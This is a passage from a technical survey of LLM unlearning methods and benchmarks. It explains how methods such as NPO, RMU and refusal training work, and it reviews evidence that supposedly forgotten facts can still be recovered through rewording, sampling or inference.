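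However, a fluent answer can still contain the fact. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which the probability taken from the target moves to answers that already had a high probability, often rephrasings of the target. In one example, the original model answered that the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After NPO, it answered, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original sentence had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, and a measure of shared wording had dropped from 1.00 to 0.20. The example is weak on its own, because a model trained on no text about her might also answer that she writes in English.

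The systematic comparison by Li, Wang and colleagues is better evidence. They sampled many answers from the original model, sorted them into bands by probability, and had a language model rate how close each answer was in meaning to the target. Answers in the most probable band were the closest. Answers after NPO were almost as close, and much closer than those of a retrained reference model. The researchers also tracked the probabilities during training. At first, both gradient ascent and NPO made the most probable alternatives even more probable. The effect persisted under NPO but later vanished under gradient ascent because the model was breaking down (in one case it repeated the word "always"). The experiments used invented biographies and a model with only a billion parameters, but the arithmetic in the table suggests that the tendency is general.

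There are at least two ways to counter it. Li, Wang and colleagues unlearn the model's own most confident answers as well as the original ones. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 5% of the authors to forget, this raised a combined score for forgetting and retained ability from 0.53 under NPO to 0.60, against 0.62 for the retrained reference. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, try to make the model uncertain. They mark the sensitive phrases in each answer and, at the first tokens of each phrase, pull the scores of the K likeliest candidates towards a single value c:

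L = (1/K) · Σ (z_i − c)²

A second term keeps the other, unmarked words close to the original model's predictions.

NPO acts on the same tokens as gradient ascent but changes the model less, so it should disturb the distrust of Talvik less, in either direction. If the bribe survives in paraphrase, the model can still infer distrust from it. Li, Wang and colleagues' method samples the model's own answers about the bribe, some of which may call Talvik corrupt or greedy. The method would then make those words less likely too, although no article contains them. Zhai and colleagues' method would probably preserve such words. If someone marks only "Norbru" and "40,000 euros" as sensitive, the second term protects the model's tendency to write "disgraced" elsewhere in the sentence.

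### Representation misdirection

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on activations and ignores the model's answers during training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed it to remove knowledge that could help someone build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They chose one layer of the model and a random vector u of length one, which stays fixed throughout. The forget loss is

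L_forget = E_F[(1/n) · Σ_t ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²]

Here n is the number of tokens in a text from the forget set, M_new(t) is the activation of the model in training at token t, and c is a number that sets how large the new activation should be. The double bars denote the length of a vector. The loss is smallest when every token of a hazardous text produces the same large, meaningless activation, which later layers can't interpret. The retain loss compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, M_old, on harmless text:

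L_retain = E_R[(1/n) · Σ_t ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²]

E_R is the average over the retain set, and n is now the length of a text from that set. Li, Pan and colleagues found that changing the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it was enough. They used biology papers and code repositories as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on their multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%, fell from 63.7% to 31.2% in biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% in cybersecurity. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge dropped by only one point, but it also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which nobody had meant to remove. Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changing three layers may obscure the knowledge more than it unlearns it.

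RMU doesn't train the model toward a target answer, so its effect on what the model says about Talvik depends on which features of the articles trigger the scrambling. If his name alone is enough, a question about hiring him will also produce noise, and the model's ratings of him will become erratic rather than neutral. If the scrambling occurs only with words about bribes and contracts, the hiring question will pass through the layer as before, and the model's distrust of him should remain.

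The retain loss is another reason to expect the distrust to stay. It keeps activations close to those of the original model, which was trained on the twenty articles. If Talvik's biography is in the retain set and his name there activates a negative association, RMU trains the model to keep that association, even though a retrained reference would never have formed it. Other methods have the same problem when their retain loss copies the original model's predictions, an option that Zhang and colleagues list. A retain loss that only trains the model to predict the biography's text does not preserve the distrust in this way.

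In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence that this kind of unlearning can change judgements outside the forget set. They unlearned the same hazardous subjects, but replaced RMU's target with the original activation plus a vector that represents a concept, such as sentiment. For the sentiment vector, they trained a simple classifier to separate positive from negative texts by their activations and used the direction it learned. Zephyr-7B correctly labelled 82.5% of the negative texts in a standard sentiment test before unlearning, 77.1% after unlearning with a random vector, and 43.9% after unlearning with the vector that points from negative to positive. With either vector, its score on the hazardous subjects fell to near chance. Unlearning with a refusal vector raised the share of harmless test instructions that Llama-3-8B refused from 3.8% to 100%.

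These texts had nothing to do with weapons, so the experiment tested for a general tilt in sentiment and provides little evidence about a learned attitude to one subject. Dang and colleagues accept that their method may mask the knowledge without erasing it. They also prove that a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost certainly close to perpendicular to any given concept, which should make ordinary RMU roughly neutral in sentiment. But their proof assumes that all directions are equally likely, and Li, Pan and colleagues drew only positive numbers for u. Random vectors were also not always harmless in practice. After one run, Mistral-7B answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93.2% of the positive texts.

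### Substitute answers: the Harry Potter experiment

In October 2023, Eldan and Russinovich of Microsoft reported in *Who's Harry Potter?* that they had made Meta's Llama-2-7b forget Harry Potter. The unlearning took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 to train the model.

Eldan and Russinovich considered gradient ascent but saw two problems with it. If the books contain "Hello. My name is Harry", penalising "Harry" mostly teaches the model to misunderstand "my name is". And if the model completes "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "Ron", penalising "Ron" merely makes "Hermione" more likely. Li, Wang and colleagues later called this effect squeezing. Eldan and Russinovich wanted to give the model a replacement for each word, the one that a model not trained on the books would have predicted.

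They estimated these replacements in two ways. First, they trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that it saw Harry Potter everywhere. Any token whose score rose in this "reinforced" copy was probably specific to the books, and they marked it down:

v_generic = v_baseline − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v is the list of scores for all possible next tokens, and α, which they set to 5, controls the strength of the correction. The correction failed when the original model was already certain of a name, because extra training could hardly raise the name's score further. So they also had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions from the books with generic equivalents, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Jon" for "Harry". They ran the original model on the translated text and used its predictions as v_baseline. Finally, they trained the model on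 the untranslated books, with the highest-scoring generic token as the correct answer at each position, which took about 150 steps.

Unlearning cut the probability of "magic" after the words "Harry Potter studies" from 22% to zero, and raised the probability of "the" from 9% to 57%. Asked who Harry Potter was, the model described a British actor, writer and director. Scores on general benchmarks fell only slightly. Eldan and Russinovich reported that the model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools and still supplied "Mudblood" as the wizards' insult for people with non-magical parents. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, tried ten prompts on the published model and got two explicit mentions of Harry Potter, one of which credited the series to Terry Pratchett. Ten prompts were enough to refute the claim that the model could no longer recall the books, but too few to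 show how much it remembered.

Eldan and Russinovich described their goal as cutting the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic" while leaving both in place. An evaluative association is also a link, but their method may not cut it, because the substitutes come from a model that is given the same story under other names. If the dictionary turns "Oren Talvik" into "Jon Weber" and "Norbru" into "a building firm", the story is still about an official who took money for a contract, and a model that would call Talvik disgraced will probably call Weber disgraced too. Training on that output would then reinforce the condemnation while removing the name of the company. The articles contain no letters of recommendation, so the method would supply no substitute for a hostile one. An engineer could add such letters to the forget set, much as Eldan and Russinovich added a million tokens of invented blog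 posts and discussions to the books. They were unsure whether the technique could remove the ideas and "cultural perspectives" in non-fiction.

### Training the model to say it does not know

Yao and colleagues objected that no answer is better than a false one, such as an invented acting career for Harry Potter. The simplest way to get no answer is to train the model on the questions in the forget set with a refusal as the correct reply:

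L_refuse(θ) = −E_F[log π_θ(r | x)]

where r is a sentence such as "I don't know". This is ordinary training on new data. A stronger version, which *CiPO* (2026) describes among its baselines, uses DPO with the refusal as the preferred answer and the original answer y as the rejected one:

L_DPO(θ) = −(1/β) · E_F[log σ(β · log(π_θ(r | x)/π_ref(r | x)) − β · log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)))]

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more likely than it was in the original model, or when the original answer becomes less likely.

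In the simple version, the probability of "Norbru" falls only because "I" becomes more likely as the first word of the reply. If a reply begins differently, say with "The company was", the loss has no direct effect on what comes next. The DPO version lowers the probability of "Norbru" directly, but again only in replies to questions in the forget set. Both versions also tend to affect replies to unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained in these ways often claimed ignorance when asked commonsense questions.

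Of these methods, refusal training gives the least reason to expect a change in the model's distrust of Talvik. It trains the model to refuse questions about the bribe, and a question about hiring him is a different prompt, so the model should keep both the fact and the judgement. If the model starts refusing every question about Talvik, it will stop rating him, but its distrust might still show in a task that mentions him only in passing.

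### Why unlearning one fact disturbs others

Most of these predictions depend on how far an update spreads beyond the forget set. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, measured this for single sentences in a small Llama model. They compared the weight change that would unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" with the changes that would unlearn other facts. By this measure, unlearning the Paris sentence also unlearns "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly.

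The cause lies in how training computes an update. For one token, the change to a layer's weight matrix is proportional to the product of two vectors, the activation a entering the layer and the gradient g coming back from the output. If a second fact has the vectors a′ and g′, the overlap between the two updates is

overlap = cos(a, a′) · cos(g, g′)

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Just before the answer, both sentences have put the model in nearly the same state: it is about to name a capital city. With cosines of 0.95 and 0.88, for example, the overlap would be 84%. Only a small part of either vector is specific to France, so most of the update falls on machinery that all such sentences share.

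Similar form seems to matter more than similar content. The German version of the Paris fact overlapped with the English version by 54%, less than the Madrid fact did, and the Russian version overlapped by only 16%. More distant facts, such as what salt contains, overlapped by around 10%. The sentence "The library is quiet" showed practically no overlap, though one everyday sentence is weak evidence. If the pattern holds for Talvik, unlearning who bribed him should damage the model's knowledge of who bribed other officials more than its opinion of him, because "The company that bribed Oren Talvik was" and "I would describe Oren Talvik as" share his name but call for very different kinds of answer.

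Sondej and Yang's remedy is to remove the shared part before computing the update. They collect activations and gradients over the whole forget set, find the directions that recur most (the average and the main directions of variation around it), and subtract them. What remains should be specific to each fact. This filter is sensible for a set of dangerous facts. For Talvik, it would probably make the unlearning of the bribe cleaner but leave the distrust even less affected, because a direction for "dishonest person" is likely to recur across many texts and the filter would remove it from the update. Sondej and Yang also note that tendencies such as deceptiveness, unlike single facts, often rest on representations that are common throughout the training data, so unlearning them would require another way to choose which directions to remove.

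## What unlearning benchmarks measure

An unlearning benchmark consists of material for a model to forget, questions to ask it afterwards and a rule for scoring its replies. The rule matters because ignorance, refusal and general damage can all stop a model from naming the company that bribed Oren Talvik. Comparing the model with one retrained without the material can distinguish these cases to some extent, which a simple count of lost answers often can't do.

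### TOFU and the truth ratio

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used fictional material to make a retrained reference model practical. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They assigned attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions in advance, because GPT-4, when left to choose, had put most of the births in the 1970s and repeatedly used words like "echoes" and "whispers" in book titles. They trained a model on all 4,000 pairs, and the task is to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because no other text mentions these people, a copy of the same base model trained only on the remaining authors can serve as the retrained reference.

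The main measure is the truth ratio, which compares the probability of wrong answers with that of the right one:

R = [(1/5) · Σ P(w | q)^(1/|w|)] / P(c | q)^(1/|c|)

Here q is the question, c is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and the sum runs over five wrong answers w. The paraphrase is necessary because training may have inflated the probability of the original wording. The lengths |w| and |c| are in tokens, and the exponents convert the probability of a whole answer into an average per token to avoid penalizing long answers.

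Take the question "Which company bribed Oren Talvik?" and suppose that the original model gives a six-token answer naming Norbru a probability of 0.262. The sixth root of 0.262 is 0.80. If five answers naming other firms have per-token probabilities of 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, their average is 0.40:

R = 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5

Suppose that after unlearning, the model gives the Norbru answer a probability of 0.0156, or 0.50 per token, and the wrong answers average 0.45 per token. The ratio is then 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9, which means the model gives Norbru only a slightly higher per-token probability than the other firms.

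Refusal training does not easily distort this measure. A model that has learned to reply "I don't know" may still have a ratio of 0.5, because the ratio is calculated from the probabilities of fixed answers rather than the model's own reply. Damage is harder to detect, because a wrecked model that gives every answer a per-token probability of 0.02 has a ratio of exactly 1.

A ratio of 1 is also not the right value for every question, since a retrained model can sometimes guess the truth. Maini and colleagues therefore compute the ratio for each question in the forget set with both the unlearned model and the reference model. They compare the two distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of the unlearned model's ratios lie below 0.7 and only 35% of the reference model's do, the gap at that point is 0.25. The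 score for forgetting is the test's p-value, and a high value counts as good forgetting. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one measured if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

That score depends on the number of questions. A gap of 0.25 gives a p-value below one in a billion with the 400 questions about 20 authors, but about 0.16 with the 40 questions about two authors, which would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. The test also doesn't account for which question each ratio belongs to, so a model that has forgotten too much about one author and too little about another could match the reference overall.

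A separate score measures damage to the knowledge the model should keep. It uses three measures (the probability of the correct answer, shared wording and the truth ratio), each calculated on three sets of questions, about the remaining fictional authors, real authors and world facts. The score is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so a single low result reduces it sharply. If eight of the numbers are 0.9 and the last is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the harmonic mean is 0.31.

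None of the four methods in the original tests scored well on both forgetting and retained ability. With two authors to forget, Llama-2-7B kept most of its abilities, but its forgetting score, a p-value, never exceeded 0.01. With larger forget sets, the models that forgot well became unusable. One unlearned model's reply about an author's career plans ended by repeating the word "running".

### MUSE

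Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. They chose base models that had not seen these texts, so they too could train a reference model with little compute. Three of their six criteria reflect what the data's owner might want. The model should not continue a passage verbatim, answer questions about its content or reveal that the passage was in its training data. The other three matter to the company that runs the model, which wants it to keep its other knowledge, even when the forget set is large or several unlearning requests arrive in succession.

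The scores for passages and questions measure how much wording a reply shares with the original text or a set answer. For privacy, Lee and colleagues used a membership test, which guesses from the probabilities a model gives to a text whether the model trained on it. They measured how well the test separates the forget set from unseen articles. Their measure, the AUC, is 0.5 when the test does no better than chance, and they compared it with the reference's:

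privacy leakage = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

The ideal value is zero, and the benchmark accepts anything within 5% of it.

The retrained reference had never seen the news articles, but it scored 20.8 out of 100 for continuing passages and 33.1 for answering questions, because some answers are easy to guess and some words overlap by chance. The model unlearned with gradient ascent scored zero on both. Lee and colleagues count this as a success on these two criteria, even though a model that had never seen the articles would have scored higher. The unlearned model also scored zero on questions about the retain set, where the reference scored 55.0. Its privacy leakage was 5.2%, close to passing the privacy test, even though it scored zero on both sets of questions.

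*GROM* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer tests on MUSE, where several methods erased all measurable memory of the forget set only by severely damaging what the model should have kept. *EvoMU* (2026) reports that results from the membership test behind the privacy score can vary considerably depending on which texts are sampled.

### Counting lost answers

WMDP, the benchmark for which Li and colleagues developed RMU, has no retrained reference model. Specialists wrote its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the specialists asked about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. The aim of unlearning here is to lower a model's accuracy on these questions while preserving its results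 on general tests of knowledge and conversation.

A model that always picks the first of the four options will score about 25%, the same as chance, and so will one whose activations turn to noise whenever a virus comes up. The score therefore measures a loss of ability, whatever the cause. Without a reference, the right score is also unknown. A model trained without the hazardous papers could probably still answer some questions from general biology, in which case a score of 25% would mean that the method had removed too much. This may be acceptable to a company that wants to prevent misuse.

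Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, chose 200 of the world's most famous people as targets. They supply no forget set, so the original model writes about each person to provide one. GPT-4 wrote test questions from Wikipedia pages, and the researchers kept those that Llama 3 8B could answer. The result is 13,131 probes:

- 3,268 sentences with a blank to fill in
- 2,879 ordinary questions
- 6,984 adversarial questions of nine kinds, including questions in other languages, questions with a hint and questions that give the model a role such as historian

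Another 11,379 probes test neighbouring knowledge. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should be unable to name the author of *The Shining* but still able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

The score again measures how much wording an answer shares with the correct one, and lower is better. The best result on Llama 3 came from instructing the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person, which lowered the average score from 79.6 to 12.8 without changing any weights. Jin and colleagues also tried refusal training, which cut the score on ordinary questions from 76.4 to 13.4 but on fill-in-the-blank sentences only from 85.9 to 72.7. On a benchmark with only ordinary questions, this method would have looked like a near-complete success.

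### Restoring what the model knew before

An unlearning method cannot score well on *RESTOR* by making the model refuse to answer or by damaging it. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people from the database Wikidata, each pairing a person with a property, such as Nelson Mandela's place of birth. They replaced many of the values with false ones, such as the United States for South Africa, and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages based on them, so that each false fact appeared about 60 times. They corrupted the model by training it on these passages. An unlearning method then had to remove the influence of the passages without access to the correct facts.

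Rezaei and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the clean model from before the corruption. To test a fact, they show the model five examples of the same property for other people and sample three answers. GPT-3.5 judges whether each answer is acceptable, and the majority verdict counts. An answer of "I don't know" is a failure if the clean model answered correctly. This test distinguishes methods that look alike on other benchmarks. Gradient ascent removed the false facts but had trouble restoring the true ones, whereas NPO restored them in most cases.

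RESTOR's design works only when the model had correct information to return to. The retrained reference model for Talvik contains no information about any bribe, so the unlearned model should contain none either, but RESTOR's rule cannot distinguish a lack of information from a refusal to answer. The design would suit a false accusation against a well-known official much better.

### Facts that follow from other facts

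A model can lose a fact but retain enough other facts to infer it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that no longer outputs that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that Mount Fuji has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Under the paper's definition, a model has unlearned a fact only if a capable adversary can't infer it from the model's remaining knowledge.

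They took 200 target facts per model from YAGO3-10, a database of more than a million subject–relation–object triples. Starting from the subject of each target, they asked the unlearned model about related triples, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the possible answers. They kept the triples that the model affirmed with enough confidence and followed them for up to three steps. A separate language model then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly these triples supported the target. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students on 50 test cases. The final score is the average relative drop in the rating:

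effectiveness = average of (rating before − rating after) / rating before

If the rating falls from 4 to 3, for example, the unlearning is scored as 25% effective. In most of the tests, this score was at least 20% lower than when the judge saw only the target triple. One target was the claim that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model became uncertain of this, but it still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target from those two claims.

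A method can also raise this score by damaging the model's other knowledge. The highest value for Llama 3 8B, 0.90, came from a method that left only 17.5% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged. Wei and colleagues also set a stricter standard than the retraining standard, which allows a model to infer the target from the retain set.

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 unlearning methods on rephrased questions and on facts that follow logically from the target. For example, if a model has to forget that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles, the test questions replace Charles's name with "Charles Philip Arthur George", ask who William's father is, or ask for the birthday of Charles's son. It found that unlearned models could still recall paraphrased answers, and that the target facts remained in the models' intermediate layers.

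In an earlier version of the paper with 13 methods, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) report an especially clear case of refusal being mistaken for forgetting. They trained Llama-2-7B to claim ignorance of 5% of the TOFU authors while continuing to train it on the rest. Its replies shared less wording with the correct answers (36.6 out of 100) than the retrained reference's did (39.6), so by that measure it had forgotten slightly more than it should have. But it still gave the correct answers a per-token probability of 87%, against 15% for the reference.

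The birthday question is especially relevant to judgements because a model has to use the link between Charles and William to answer it, without stating that link. A question about hiring Talvik would work similarly if the model infers its distrust of him from the bribe each time. Success on the birthday question therefore gives some indirect evidence about inferred judgements, but none about distrust that the model stores separately.

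*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh et al., 2026) tries to define more exactly how far forgetting should spread. Its benchmark, SUITE, has four topics: the *Challenger* disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts, and each fact has three kinds of question. A direct question asks how many seconds after lift-off *Challenger* broke apart. A reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. An indirect question mentions only "the disaster of January 1986". Every question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it in answer to any of them.

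SUITE's examples of knowledge to keep span 16 levels of distance from the topic, from other facts about the same shuttle to unrelated accidents. They also include questions that share a sentence pattern with the material to be forgotten (how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres) or share words with it (the depth of the Challenger Deep). One question asks which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger". After unlearning with an older dataset that lacked such examples, only one of six methods left the model still able to give the correct answer, L.

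The stricter questions changed the results considerably. After RMU training on that older dataset, a small Llama model could answer direct questions about only 4% of the *Challenger* facts. The figure was 80% when indirect questions were included and 100% on reverse questions. With NPO, it was 16% on direct questions and 96% on all three kinds together. Training on SUITE's own data reduced NPO's total to 12% but left RMU's at 100%. Peleg and colleagues have no retrained model for comparison, because the Llama model learned these facts in its original training. They deliberately count a refusal as forgetting, and they designed their own method to produce refusals because models trained with other methods often replied with gibberish or harmful inventions.

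### Unlearning decisions

*DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tests choices between options instead of written answers. These choices are classifications of customer requests, although the name suggests judgements. In the main dataset, a model reads a message to a bank and assigns probabilities to 77 categories, such as a question about the timing of a transfer. Wu and Lim delete single examples, groups of related examples or whole categories from the training data, and train a reference model without them. The deleted categories remain as options.

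The benchmark compares the full set of probabilities with the reference's. Its distance measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones:

progress = 1 − distance(unlearned, reference) / distance(original, reference)

In one test, the original model's distance from the reference was 0.608. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, reduced it to 0.249, so progress was 1 − 0.249/0.608 ≈ 0.59. With the same settings, SimNPO passed the benchmark's minimum test for 19 of 20 models, but progress varied widely and was sometimes negative with a different random seed.

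A count of lost answers would have missed an important difference between SimNPO and RMU. SimNPO removed 78% as much probability from the deleted categories as retraining did, and RMU removed 72% as much. But SimNPO's progress was 0.56 and RMU's was 0.04, which means RMU left the overall distribution almost as far from the reference as before.

The reference's accuracy on messages from deleted categories depended on how Wu and Lim posed the question. When they offered it all 77 categories, it classified 27% of these messages correctly, because it could use the category names. When they offered only the four deleted categories and eight random others, the figure was 80%. When they replaced the names with meaningless codes, it was zero. A tester comparing an unlearned model's decisions about Talvik with a reference's would therefore have to give both models the same options in the same words.

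### Testing the metrics

*OpenUnlearning* (2025), a toolkit that brings together methods and tests from TOFU and MUSE, also compares 12 metrics on models known either to contain the target knowledge or to lack it. A metric is faithful if it separates the two groups. It is robust if harmless changes, such as storing the weights with less precision, don't make the knowledge seem to return, and if relearning doesn't raise the score faster than it does for a reference model trained without the forget set.

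*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applied a similar procedure to 13 metrics on a model that processes images and text. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was the most faithful, but less robust than the truth ratio. Fill-in-the-blank and classification questions were robust but relatively poor at distinguishing the two groups. A simple measure of shared wording had the best combined score, which is surprising because refusals can easily lower such measures in text-only tests. The study covered one base model and excluded unlearned models that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness, so it gives little information about heavily damaged models.

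### Whether any benchmark asks for a judgement

None of the question types these papers describe asks a model to rate, characterise or make a decision about a forgotten subject. The table lists the question types, along with whatever comes closest to doing this.

| Benchmark | Reference without the forget set | Questions | Closest to a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Yes | Open questions about invented authors | Questions about careers, with a set answer |
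| MUSE | Yes | Passages to continue; questions about their content | Any opinion printed in the text |
| WMDP | No | Four-option questions on science and computing | None |
| RWKU | No | Blanks, open questions and nine adversarial forms | Role-play, but with a factual question |
| RESTOR | Yes, the clean model | The value of a person's property | None |
| Wei and colleagues | No | Yes, no or unknown for related triples | None |
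| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Rephrased, renamed, reversed and one-step questions | One-step questions that use the fact unstated |
| SUITE | No | Direct, reverse and indirect questions | Sensitive facts about real people |
| DecisionUnlearn-Bench | Yes | A choice among categories | A decision about a customer's message |

GPT-4 wrote the thousands of questions in TOFU and MUSE. A few may concern someone's reputation, but the benchmarks would still score the answers as facts. If a BBC article calls a minister incompetent, MUSE could test whether the model repeats the word, but not whether the model's own descriptions of the minister have become more hostile. TOFU excludes what it calls behaviour-level unlearning, such as making a model forget bad habits, on the grounds that alignment research already deals with it.

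A purely factual score can overlook how an answer portrays a person, as an example from SUITE shows. One question asks which widely publicised incident of 2007 came to represent Britney Spears's crisis. The correct answer is that she shaved her head, but after unlearning with NPO, the model named an invented sex scandal instead. This reply counts towards successful forgetting because it does not reveal the fact, but it could give a reader a worse opinion of her than the truth would.

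RWKU would be the easiest of these benchmarks to extend to evaluative associations, since models have probably learned attitudes toward most of its 200 celebrities. But it has no retrained reference model to show how a model that had never read about them would rate them. *OpenUnlearning*'s check of metrics would not help either, because it sorts models only by whether they contain the target knowledge. A model that rates Talvik as untrustworthy but has lost all trace of the bribe would be grouped with the models without that knowledge.

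## Whether the unlearned facts are gone

A model's distrust of Oren Talvik can outlast its knowledge of the bribe only if that knowledge is gone. Most of the unlearned models that researchers have examined closely still contained some of the targeted information. The amount is harder to determine because several of the studies report no result for a retrained reference model. The researchers below questioned the models or inspected their internals without training them further, so they would have missed any information that only relearning brings back.

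### Asking the same questions differently

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearned models that score well on a benchmark still do so when the questions are reworded. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on all 200 invented authors in TOFU and applied six unlearning methods to it. Four of the methods (NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO) change the weights. AltPO does this by penalising the original answers and rewarding plausible alternatives. The other two, SPUL and ICUL, steer the model through its input. SPUL adds a few learned vectors, and ICUL adds worked examples that include a wrong answer. Because neither changes the weights, they can only suppress the facts, not remove them.

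Gupta and colleagues first computed TOFU's forgetting score, a p-value that is high when the model's truth ratios resemble those of a retrained reference model. They then had a second language model reword the 40 questions about two forgotten authors in eight general ways, such as giving the unlearned model a role to play or posing the question as a hypothetical. When an attempt failed, the second model revised it and tried again. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. They ran this test only on the four methods that change the model's weights.

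| Method | Forgetting score, 2 authors | Forgetting score, 20 authors | Leaks under reworded questions, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | Not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | Not tested |
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |

Unlearning lowered the leak rate by only 3 to 15 percentage points. SimNPO had a near-perfect score of 0.999, yet three quarters of the replies contained leaks. The leak rate also ranged from 45% to 95% depending on the type of rewording, so testing only one type could be very misleading.

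The leak rates are uncertain, partly because the scoring model can misjudge replies. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand without seeing their scores and agreed with the model's verdict on seven. In one of the three disagreements, the unlearned model had described a florist and a game developer as an architect and a journalist. Both occupations were wrong, but the reply scored 0.739, apparently because the sentence had the right form. Another wrong reply scored 0.213, just enough to count as a leak, while a reply that did reveal the fact scored 0.190 and did not count. Gupta and colleagues point out that the scores correlate at 0.924 with a measure of shared wording. That offers limited reassurance, because NPO tends to produce fluent sentences with the wrong details, which share much of their wording with the truth. Ten replies chosen for variety are too few to show how far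 off the rates are.

A model retrained without the forget set would also "leak" to some extent. In the study's main example, SimNPO's model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which a model that had never read about him might well guess from his surname. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model trained on TOFU without the forget set still revealed the target information in a considerable portion of its replies, including some answers that seem hard to guess. This is probably because the forgotten authors resemble the remaining ones. Gupta and colleagues give no leak rate for such a model, so it is unclear how much of the 72.8% is retained knowledge rather than inference.

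Guessing can't explain all the leaks, though. After NPO, the model reproduced verbatim a 27-word sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his style. A model trained without that sentence would be extremely unlikely to produce it. Leak scores for matched questions were also only weakly correlated between methods, from −0.02 to 0.29. If most leaks were lucky guesses, the same easy questions should leak whichever method the researchers used. This evidence is weaker, because noisy scoring would also lower the correlations.

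The model leaked far less when Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven other languages without adversarial rewording. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. But a reply counted as a leak only if it shared enough wording with the reference answer, and a correct reply in Arabic script shares none with an English sentence unless someone translates one of them first. The model had also learned about the authors only in English and may never have been able to answer in Japanese. Without a leak rate for the original model in each language, the low figures are weak evidence of forgetting.

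Even the original wording can bring a fact back if a tester asks often enough. Benchmarks usually have the model pick the most probable token at every step, whereas chatbots normally draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. *Leak@k* (2025) measures how likely the forgotten information is to appear when a model generates k replies in this second way. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, information that seemed to have gone reliably reappeared. If each reply reveals the fact with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

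1 − (1 − p)^k

In the worked example of gradient ascent, two steps reduced the probability of "Norbru" from 70% to 15% and made "a" the most probable token. A test that used only the most probable token would never produce the company's name. Ten random draws would have a 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%, chance of including it at least once. Here too, the tester needs the retrained reference's rate for comparison.

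### Two ways of hiding an answer

Researchers can also look for the information inside the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined published models to which other people had applied unlearning methods using WMDP's cybersecurity material. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

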